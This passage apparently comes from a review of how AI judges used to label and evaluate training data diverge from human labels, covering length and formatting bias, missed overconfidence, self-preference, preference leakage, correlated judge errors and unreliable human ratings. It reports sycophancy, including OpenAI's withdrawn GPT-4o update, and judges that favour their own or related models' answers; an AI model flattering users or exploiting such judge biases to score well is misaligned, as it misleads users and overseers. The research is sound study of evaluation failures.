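Maia Polo and colleagues used a regression. They assumed that a judge's underlying score for a response, or for one response over another, follows people's score plus an adjustment for features of the text:

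$$Z_{\text{judge}} = b\,Z_{\text{human}} + \gamma^{\top} X$$

*X* holds features such as length and the amount of bold text. γ is positive when the judge gives a feature more weight than people do and negative when it gives less. On about 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, γ for length was negative for all six judges, from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for GPT-4.1-nano. When a response was one standard deviation longer than its rival, GPT-4.1 therefore scored it 0.54 lower on a log-odds scale than people's preferences would predict. γ for length was also negative on BigGen Bench, where people rated single responses against a rubric. These judges may still have favored long answers, but less than people did.

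Mikhailov and colleagues found the opposite. Ten of their twelve judges chose the longer response more often than the annotators did on the same pairs. *MTalk-Bench* also reports a stronger preference for length in AI judges (17.3%) than in people (12.9%).

The conflict may come from how the human labels were collected. Arena voters compare answers to their own questions and can vote as quickly as they like. The *PRIMEAPE* annotators earned $25 an hour, spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, checked facts where necessary and wrote a reason for every choice. People who read that carefully may be less impressed by length. The analyses differ too, since the regression holds other features of the text constant and the *PRIMEAPE* comparison does not. Until someone compares both groups on the same pairs, researchers who claim that AI judges overvalue length need to specify whose labels they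 are using as the reference.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers only on surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters. The best classifier predicted 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues can't tell from these data whether people vote partly on length and style or better models write in a recognisable style.

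Attempts to remove the influence of length can also overcorrect and favour short responses. RewardBench, a test for reward models, was designed so that the correct response would never be longer than the incorrect one. According to Chen and colleagues, picking the shorter response is right on 59.7% of its pairs. The test would therefore overrate a labeller biased towards brevity.

### Formatting

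The evidence on formatting is more consistent. Four of Soumik's five AI judges strongly preferred markdown to plain prose with the same content. Soumik tested the pairs in both orders, so position can't explain the preference. On 30 of these pairs, two people preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges preferred it 73–97% of the time and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time.

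With 30 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of roughly 18 points, so people may well have a moderate lean of their own. The gap is still too large to be chance for the judges near the top of the range. Using a regression with different judges and data, Maia Polo and colleagues also found that all six judges gave bold text more weight than Chatbot Arena voters did, with γ between +0.25 for GPT-4.1 and +0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B.

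The matched rewrites show that the formatting itself caused the preference, but the texts are artificial and the human sample is tiny. The regression uses thousands of real votes, but answers with bold text may also have something else that judges like. Soumik's judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the lean could be quite different in the newest models.

### Confident wording, and edits that should change a verdict

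A judge that ignored order, length and formatting could still be a poor labeller, because it might also ignore things that matter. Chen and colleagues therefore measured two quantities. Let *J*(*x*) be the judge's verdict on a text and *T*(*x*) the text after an edit. Then

$$S = P\big(J(x) = J(T(x))\big) \ \text{for edits that should not matter}$$

$$R = P\big(J(x) \neq J(T(x))\big) \ \text{for edits that should}$$

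*S* is stability and *R* is sensitivity. A judge that gave every text the same verdict would have perfect stability and no sensitivity, so a high *S* means little without *R*.

Chen and colleagues asked seven judges, across four domains, whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits changed the formatting, register or order of clauses, which should not affect the judges' answers. Other edits should affect them because they widened a claim's scope ("in this basin" to "in all basins") or made it more confident ("may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves").

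One model wrote the edits and another checked them, but people decided which edits should change the verdict. Three annotators saw each of 478 pairs of sentences alongside the evidence, without knowing which sentence was the original. They marked which sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. On average, any two annotators agreed on 85% of the pairs. An edit counted only if most of the annotators read it as intended, which left 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that should not. Edits that only added length were excluded because the annotators could not agree on whether the extra words changed the claim.

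On average, the judges kept their verdict on nearly all the edits that should not matter (a stability of 0.945), but changed it on only about a third of those that should (a sensitivity of 0.319). Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Stability is high partly because Chen and colleagues converted the judges' scores into verdicts using a cut-off that kept each judge's stability at 0.90 or above. A looser cut-off would have raised sensitivity and lowered stability. The annotators also compared the two sentences side by side, while the judges scored each sentence separately, which probably made small differences harder to detect. Still, the judges were asked directly about overclaiming, and they would presumably detect less of it under a general instruction to pick the better response.

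All seven judges missed added confidence more often than added scope. Average sensitivity was 0.262 for confidence and 0.383 for scope, although both kinds of edit changed a sentence's length by a median of about 5%. The judges most often missed the removal of a hedge such as "may" (sensitivity 0.210). There were only three annotators, but any two of them agreed on confidence edits 89% of the time, so careful readers can see the difference.

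This experiment shows that judges often fail to penalise a confident tone that the evidence doesn't support, not that they prefer a confident tone. Even without such a preference, a policy will tend to drop hedges in training if doing so isn't penalised and occasionally makes an answer look better. Human labels may not prevent this, because people like confidence. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which annotators sometimes favoured assertive answers over truthful ones.

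### Reasoning, feeling and moral judgment

Some differences concern what makes an answer good rather than how it looks. In Maia Polo and colleagues' regression, Arena voters gave more weight to how creative and engaging an answer was than any of the six judges did. The researchers note that people often use Arena to play with models and that nobody had told the judges to value creativity.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, looked for a similar gap in 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked the answers to each question by votes and divided the ranks into four levels of engagement. They then asked language models to write an answer for each level. Another model scored every answer for logic, emotional appeal and expressive style, and its scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 with those of human raters on a sample.

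The models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations to make answers more engaging. Real answers tended to get more votes if they were emotional and expressive, and slightly fewer if they used explicit logic. A statistical rule that predicted the intended engagement level of AI-written answers almost perfectly (Spearman's ρ = 0.95) had almost no predictive value for real answers (ρ = −0.07).

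Those results concern how models write, not how they label. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test closer to labelling, in which four AI judges ranked real answers. Claude's rankings correlated weakly with the votes (0.18), while the rankings from the ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama judges had either no correlation or a slightly negative one.

However, votes on a website are a doubtful measure of what people value, because they depend on who saw the answer and when, and a joke can get more votes than a careful explanation. When 100 people compared AI-written answers with real ones, they said they would rather endorse the AI answer in 60% of comparisons, even though they nearly always thought the real one sounded more human. AI judges that reward explicit reasoning may therefore match what people choose when they compare two answers, but not what they respond to when they browse.

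Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared language models with a representative sample of Americans on moral questions in a 2025 article in *PNAS*. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did. In dilemmas about breaking a moral rule to bring about a better outcome, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no", so they reversed their advice when the researchers reworded the question to make "no" mean the opposite. Rewording a question in this way isolates the lean towards "no", just as swapping two responses isolates the effect of their order.

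Comparisons of models with and without fine-tuning suggested that these biases come from the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot. The models were making or advising on decisions, not labelling pairs of responses. But an AI labeller with the same biases would probably favour answers that advise against acting, and a policy trained on its labels could develop those biases too.

### Replacing the judge

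If judges lean in different ways, a developer who replaces the judge also changes what the labels measure. Yang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and with successive releases of MiniMax's M2. They used four datasets to compare each judge with the next in its series.

Only going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a clear improvement, on LLMBar (from 46% to 62% accuracy) and on Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before. GLM-5.1 was the best judge on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on the PandaLM test set, and mimo-v2-pro on Chatbot Arena.

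More accurate judges were less sensitive to order. Across the eight judges in the two series, accuracy on LLMBar had a correlation of −0.96 with the rate of changed verdicts. This result comes from one dataset and two model families, and even MiniMax-M2.7 changed its verdict on 14.7% of pairs. If a policy's score rises after a judge upgrade, a developer can't tell from the score alone whether the policy improved, the judge became more accurate, or the judge's biases changed. Relabelling a sample of earlier pairs with both the old and new judges would help to separate these explanations.

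Switching to a different AI judge may do little to correct biases that most judges share. Maia Polo and colleagues found much the same pattern in all six judges they studied, which gave less weight than people did to length and creativity and more to bold text. They suggest that these biases come from similar training data and methods.

### Putting the differences into words

A judge's own explanations are a poor guide to its leans. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges could give reasons that fitted their verdicts even when those verdicts went against the human choice. Findeis and colleagues instead infer the principles from the labels. Their method reverses Constitutional AI by looking for a short list of principles from which a language model can reconstruct the labels it was given:

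$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with } |c| \le n$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> are the original labels, *p*<sub>M</sub>(*c*) are the labels that model *M* produces when it follows the list *c*, and *n* is the maximum number of principles allowed in the list.

1. A language model sees each pair with its label and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
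2. A clustering algorithm groups principles that are nearly the same.
3. The method keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. The model applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first response, the second, or neither if the principle isn't relevant.
5. The method discards principles that don't help to predict the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top *n*.

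Findeis and colleagues tested the method on labels that a model would not guess. They took pairs of responses that four people had labelled and reversed the majority's choice on each pair. They then derived principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without the principles and 66% with them, so the principles evidently captured something that GPT-4o would not have assumed. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same principles, so a reconstruction may fail because of the model that applies the principles.

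A developer can use this method to compare human and AI labellers by applying one list of principles to pairs that both have labelled. If "prefer the response with more formatting" matched 75% of the AI labels and 55% of the human ones, the developer would know what to change in the AI labeller's instructions.

The principles may not be the labellers' reasons. Different lists can fit the same labels, and a principle about thoroughness may fit them only because thorough answers are long. Maia Polo and colleagues' later regression is better at separating overlapping features, and it tests whether each difference between judges and people could be due to chance. However, it can find differences only in features that researchers thought to include, and Maia Polo and colleagues started with a list of 47. Inverse Constitutional AI could suggest features missing from such a list for the regression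 to test.

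## Bias when AI models also judge the result

Suppose people compare a policy trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels and prefer each half the time. The AI labeller adds one point to an answer's Bradley-Terry score for using markdown, a preference people don't share. The policy trained on AI labels uses markdown in 90% of its answers, and the other policy uses it in 50%. If the same AI judges the result, it will pick the policy trained on its labels in about 59% of comparisons. The extra nine percentage points come entirely from formatting, but a paper that reported only the win rate would make that policy look better aligned.

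Evaluation is circular whenever the evaluator has the same biases as the model that labelled the training data. Sharma and colleagues distinguish three roles: the critic labels responses, the evaluator scores the finished policy, and the teacher writes answers for the policy to imitate. Their experiments used the same model and prompt for labelling and scoring, so they can't show whether people would prefer the finished policy's responses.

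An AI evaluator that compares its own answers with another model's may favour its own, which is called self-preference. It may also favour models trained on its answers or a related model's, which is called preference leakage. When a policy labels its own training data, the final comparison can still be fair if an unrelated evaluator makes it. Lee and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both base their main results on human evaluations, so bias in AI evaluators is unlikely to explain them.

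### Self-preference and better answers

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models favoured their own news summaries, and that models better at recognising their own text favoured it more. But a strong model may prefer its own summaries because they are better, and summaries have no answer key to check this against.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check every answer. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Judges that solved more problems were better at picking the correct answer (correlations of 0.71 to 0.90). On maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was right about 97% of the time. This supports the explanation that judges often prefer their own answers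 because those answers are better.

The same model did much worse on the problems it had got wrong and its rival had got right. It chose its own wrong answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Both results can hold because a strong model seldom fails where a weaker one succeeds. In general, stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they chose their own answer more often than weaker models did.

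Even this doesn't prove that a judge favours an answer because it wrote it. A judge that has misunderstood a problem may accept any answer that makes the same mistake, or simply guess. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions on which judge *J* had given a worse answer than a rival *R*, and found another model *K* whose answer was also worse than *R*'s. They then measured

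$$\Delta(x) = s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R)$$

where *s*<sub>J</sub> is the probability that the judge picks the first of the two answers listed, and *o* marks whose answer it is. If the judge is merely confused, Δ should be about zero.

Across 16 models and nine datasets, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method measured. In half of the tests, the remaining self-preference was no longer statistically significant. In the rerun of the 2024 summary experiment, none remained. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles a 49% chance of winning, compared with about 67% for other models' inferior summaries. However, GPT-5 rather than human judges decided which summaries were inferior.

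The average obscures some large effects because judges with a negative Δ offset those with a positive one. On factual questions, the excess grew steadily with the size of the Qwen2.5 judge, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 points at 72 billion. The largest judge gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance and other models' wrong answers about 43%. That comparison uses only 50 questions, but the trend agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding about stronger models. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results, with wider margins of error, when they used only control answers that made the same mistake as the judge, so a shared mistake can't explain all of the excess.

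The two studies had different results on whether reasoning reduces a judge's bias toward its own answers. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and some Qwen judges favored their own answers more after reasoning. Reasoning may make a judge more accurate without making it less biased.

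A judge that also labels the training data can be a bad evaluator even if it doesn't favour its own answers. Suppose it accepts a certain kind of wrong answer regardless of who wrote it. It will reward that answer when labelling, the policy will learn to produce it, and the judge will accept it when evaluating the policy. The evaluation would be circular even though Roytburg and colleagues' control would find no self-preference.

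### Judges and their relatives

An AI judge can also favour models from its own family, meaning models that the same developer built on similar data. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare answers from all four, with each pair shown in both orders, for 9,312 verdicts. Each judge saw answers from another model in its family and from models in other families, but never its own.

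Awuni and colleagues show that comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families measures answer quality as well as bias. By this measure, Qwen looked heavily biased, because the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% support and the other families 46% on average. Yi looked unbiased, with a gap of about zero. But across the verdicts of all four judges, Qwen's answers did best and Yi's did worst. Awuni and colleagues therefore compare the support that different judges give to the same family.

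| Family of the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

In all four model families, including Yi, AI judges favoured outputs from their own family. To test whether quality explained this, two annotators labelled 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. Adding the choices they agreed on to the statistical model left the family effect almost unchanged (a coefficient of 0.38, compared with 0.37 without them). The annotators agreed on only 266 of the pairs, so they may have missed smaller differences in quality.

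Familiarity may partly explain why judges prefer answers from their own model family. On average, the judges assigned words in those answers about twice the probability they assigned to words in other families' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, since something else could make same-family text both easier to predict and better liked. All the models are a few generations old, and the study tested no closed models as judges.

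### Preference leakage

A model can acquire a judge's preferences through training even if the two belong to different model families. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having three "teacher" models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, answer the same 30,000 prompts. A separate copy of a small model, such as Mistral-7B, was fine-tuned on each teacher's answers. The paper then compared these "students" in pairs on two standard sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, with the teachers as judges.

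Let *W*<sub>ij</sub> be the win rate of teacher *i*'s student according to judge *j*. The leakage score measures how far each judge's verdict on its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' verdicts:

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii} - \bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - \bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right], \qquad \bar{W}_i = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}, \quad \bar{W}_j = \frac{W_{jj} + W_{ji}}{2}$$

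The score averaged 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students. If the two students were evenly matched overall, each judge would have given its own student about 62% of the wins, and the other judge would have given that student about 38%. Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
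|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example) | 2.8% |

In all these cases the students imitated written answers. The effect was much smaller in RLAIF, where students learn from preference labels. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on human-written answers, had GPT-4o and Gemini label pairs of its responses, and applied direct preference optimization. The leakage score was 5.2%, equivalent to a student getting about 52.6% of its wins from its own labeller and 47.4% from the other judge. A label conveys less of the teacher's style than a written answer because it only records a choice between two texts that the student wrote.

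A bias of two or three points still matters when AI and human labels produce nearly equal policies, as Lee and colleagues found for summaries. The 5.2% figure comes from one pair of judges and one small student model, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the bias elsewhere.

The score also measures only differences between two judges, so it cannot detect a bias they share. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had scores of −0.1% and 1.7% with the two kinds of student. These scores could mean that neither judge favoured its student, or that both had the same tastes and so favoured the same answers. A comparison with human verdicts could show which is true.

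Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent leakage. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' responses, the judges did about as well as chance. But a simple classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written a response 82% of the time, so the teachers had influenced their students' writing in recognisable ways. Rewriting the responses to remove their style roughly halved the leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges (from 17.5% to 9.0%), but reduced it less between the Llama and Gemini judges (from 18.8% to 14.6%). *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also reports that rewriting responses in a single style reduces self-preference.

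### Where AI and human verdicts part

The clearest disagreement comes from pairs that people had already labelled. Li and colleagues selected pairs in which one response came from a model they class as GPT-4's student, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, and had GPT-4 judge them. They calculated how often GPT-4 chose the student's response when people had preferred the other, and subtracted how often it made the opposite error. A judge that erred equally often in both directions would score zero, however many errors it made. GPT-4 scored 17.8 points in the students' favour. Leakage may not explain all of this, because the students' responses may have had other features that GPT-4 tends to favour.

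Effects on overall rankings are harder to see. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), and ranked GPT-4 itself one place higher. Differences that small could easily arise because the two sites use different questions.

Other AI-judged rankings follow human ones closely. Li and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 96.7% between Arena-Hard and human votes on LMArena's hard prompts. Han and Kim's best judges also ranked models much as Arena voters did. These rankings cover models of very different ability from many developers, so a judge's bias of a few points seldom changes the order. The same bias matters much more when comparing AI labels with human labels, because the two policies often start from the same model and the labeller's preferences are one of the main differences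 between them. Li and colleagues trained no policy on human preference labels, so their experiments don't directly measure the bias in that comparison.

### What the remedies leave uncorrected

The simplest precaution is to use an evaluator from a different model family than the labeller, as the *RLTHF* comparison did with GPT-4o's labels and a Claude judge. As far as outsiders can tell, this removes the bias toward closely related models. But most developers don't disclose which models' outputs they trained on, and Li and colleagues found that the bias can persist even when a model learns from another's outputs indirectly, through an intermediate model.

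An evaluator unrelated to the labeller can still share its biases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often nine judges from seven model families made mistakes on the same items. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were checked against the majority view of 100 people. Their errors were almost as correlated across families (0.39 on average) as within them (0.44). The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56).

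Panels of judges have the same problem. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, by the formula for correlated judges given earlier. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But the result was much the same on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the correct choice is known. There the nine were equivalent to two independent judges, and the panel's accuracy was 92.7%, compared with 95.5% for its best member.

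A panel may still be better than a judge picked at random. Verga and colleagues, who proposed such panels in 2024, found that a panel of several small models outperformed a single large judge. Kohli's results are consistent with this because they compare the panel with its best member, which a developer can't identify without trusted labels. A panel also reduces the effect of a judge's preference for models from its own family. If one judge in four gives such a model 6.7 extra points of support, the panel's average rises by only about 1.7 points.

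Sampling one judge repeatedly helps even less. When Yang and colleagues took five votes from Qwen3-1.7B instead of one, its accuracy on LLMBar rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the errors in repeated votes were correlated at 0.94 or higher. Juries of models from different families also did worse than independent judges would. In the markdown example at the start of this section, averaging the verdicts of nine judges with the same bias would reduce the margin of error but still give the AI-trained policy an incorrect 59%.

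Tasks with checkable answers don't need an AI judge. A piece of code passes or fails its tests regardless of who labelled the training data. But Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and more on subjective ones, such as writing, so checkable tasks are most available where circular evaluation does the least harm. A policy's mathematics score is also weak evidence of whether it gives considerate advice.

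Calibration against human verdicts also reduces bias on subjective questions. In Li and colleagues' test on human-labelled pairs, telling GPT-4 to avoid the bias didn't help (the bias was 18.3 points), and reasoning helped slightly (15.6 points). Calibrating its scores on a separate set of examples cut the bias to 7.3 points, which still noticeably favoured the student models.

Blind human evaluation addresses this bias most directly. People who don't know which policy wrote which answer compare the two policies' answers, and an AI judge compares the same answers. The difference between the human and AI win rates shows how far the judge departs from those people. Human evaluation costs more than an AI judge, and a few hundred comparisons are too few to detect a bias of two or three percentage points. If the evaluators come from the same pool of workers as the people who labelled the training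 data, the evaluation can also be circular and favour the policy trained on human labels.

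## Weaknesses of human labels as the standard

When an AI label contradicts a human label, either the AI or the person may be wrong. Suppose one response in each pair really is better, and that a person identifies it with probability *h* and an AI judge with probability *a*, independently. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the AI is

$$P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h) + h(1-a)}$$

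In the earlier example, where the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 85%, the AI is right in 61% of their disagreements. If the two accuracies are swapped, the AI and the person disagree just as often, but the AI is right in only 39% of their disagreements. A developer who had only the two sets of labels couldn't tell which of the two was more accurate. The developer would need separate evidence about the human labels, such as whether people make the same choices when asked again and whether they miss errors that a careful reader finds.

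### Labels without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that labels often record no preference at all on the value-laden questions that matter most for alignment. RLHF assumes that annotators have preferences, that the task captures them, and that combining many labels recovers a signal when annotators differ. Critics have mostly attacked the third assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues want researchers to test the other two first, because combining labels cannot recover preferences that annotators never had.

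One criticism of using human labels as the standard draws on survey research. In 1964, Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers that were close to random. Later studies found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when the same treatment is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

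Ghafouri and colleagues place annotations on a spectrum from no signal to strong signal. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where one person had rated the same answer from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted these cases by the probable reason for the ratings.

| Probable source of the rating | Cases | Example | One person's ratings | Proposed handling |
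|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Fault in the measurement | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
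| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good | 63, 85 | Use for training |

These counts don't show how common each type is, because the search kept only inconsistent ratings. The sorting also depended on the researchers' view of whether anyone could have a preference about, say, a greeting. They acknowledge that a missing preference and a very unstable one can look the same. Rating something on a 100-point scale is also harder than choosing between options. Someone who would always choose the polite greeting over a rude one may not know whether to rate the polite one 50 or 100.

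To detect weak preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking the same question twice, rewording it, reversing the order of the responses, and comparing answers to related questions. For a person *a* who rates a set of items *X* under two conditions, the consistency score is

$$C_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_a(x,c_1) - r_a(x,c_2)| \le \tau\,\big]$$

where *r*<sub>a</sub> is the rating, *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the conditions (two dates or two wordings, for example), and τ is the largest difference that counts as consistent.

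Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether people rate a prompt differently when it is reworded. They used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They judged three pairs of these prompts to be equivalent, but a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

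However, the two reactor prompts may not be equivalent. People rated the first about 15 points more harmful on average, so many of them may have seen a difference that the researchers did not. Consistency checks also can't detect a misunderstanding that an annotator applies consistently. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every check, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

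### Noise or unusual views

Filtering out the less consistent annotators seems to change the PluriHarms harm ratings less than Ghafouri and colleagues report. They say it reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. In the simulations described in the paper's appendix, five-annotator panels drawn from the more consistent half reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. The 13 points is the gap between the mean ratings of the two halves, so removing one half would shift the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

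The choice of prompts also makes reversals more likely. Li and colleagues aimed to place 64% of the prompts at the middle three of eleven harm levels, where a small change in ratings can push the majority across the threshold of 50. Still, a reversal on one prompt in nine is a large effect to get from choosing which annotators to keep.

Whether the filter removes noise depends on how it measures inconsistency. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues used the spread of each person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm:

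$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of as many of } a\text{'s ratings chosen at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within the theme as they do across random prompts. But prompts on the same theme can differ in severity. Suppose one person rates five prompts, from mild to severe, at 90, 92, 95, 95 and 98, and another rates them at 10, 20, 40, 70 and 95. If random sets of each person's ratings have a variance of 900, the first person's ratio is about 0.01 and the second's is about 1.1. The filter would remove the second person, whose ratings may follow severity more closely.

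Annotators with higher ratios also gave lower harm ratings (correlation −0.65). Noise could explain this, because people who move the slider at random average about 50, which looks permissive if most prompts are fairly harmful. A real difference of opinion could also explain it, if permissive people reserve high ratings for the worst prompts while strict people give high ratings to a whole theme. Ratings of harmless prompts could help separate these explanations, because careless people, unlike permissive ones, would rate such prompts as more harmful than others do. Asking people to rate the same prompts again would also help, since a permissive person with settled views should give similar ratings both times.

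Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so the filter probably doesn't remove any one social group, though it could still remove a point of view. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male or liberal annotators gave somewhat lower harm ratings, and they argue that such disagreement is systematic rather than just noise.

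Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model. Their strongest evidence is the repeated PRISM ratings, which show that some individual labels carry little information. The evidence for discarding annotators based on the spread of their ratings is much weaker.

### Mistakes that careful people share

Collecting repeat labels from the same people can't reveal a mistake they make every time. For instance, the crowdworkers who labelled Anthropic's harmlessness data often rewarded evasive answers because they were judging only harm. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that crowdworkers often penalised such answers when judging overall quality.

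One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts, including summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Another group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other error, and much more than factual errors or misstatements of the material in the prompt. People may therefore reward or punish evasion depending on their instructions.

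The low weight on factual errors could mean crowdworkers didn't mind them or didn't notice them. To test this, Hosking and colleagues had models answer in an assertive or a cautious tone, and marked each kind of error in 300 of the examples themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. Crowdworkers also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the models' normal tone, but the researchers found that they contained fewer.

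Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality, though good answers may tend to sound more assertive. The crowdworkers don't appear to have been careless, since in over 97% of the attention checks they gave a lower score to an answer that belonged to a different prompt. But they also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, although putting a statement under the wrong prompt doesn't make it false. Their overall impression of an answer seems to have influenced their judgment of its details.

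The "experts" in this comparison were the researchers themselves, who acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. The study therefore compares quick readers with careful ones, and doesn't show how crowdworkers compare with doctors or lawyers. Specialists also disagree with one another, as they must have done in the medical study where an AI judge matched at least one expert far more often than it matched the majority. A specialist's training helps most with spotting false statements, and less with judging how bluntly a patient would want to be told something.

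### Flattery

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests, can affect labels even if the annotator reads carefully. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then used a regression on these features to predict which response people had chosen.

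Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful responses. Optimising responses against the reward model for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained about its flattery. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in a trial had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.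 This is one company's explanation, not a controlled test, but here a few testers' impressions were a better warning than the users' ratings.

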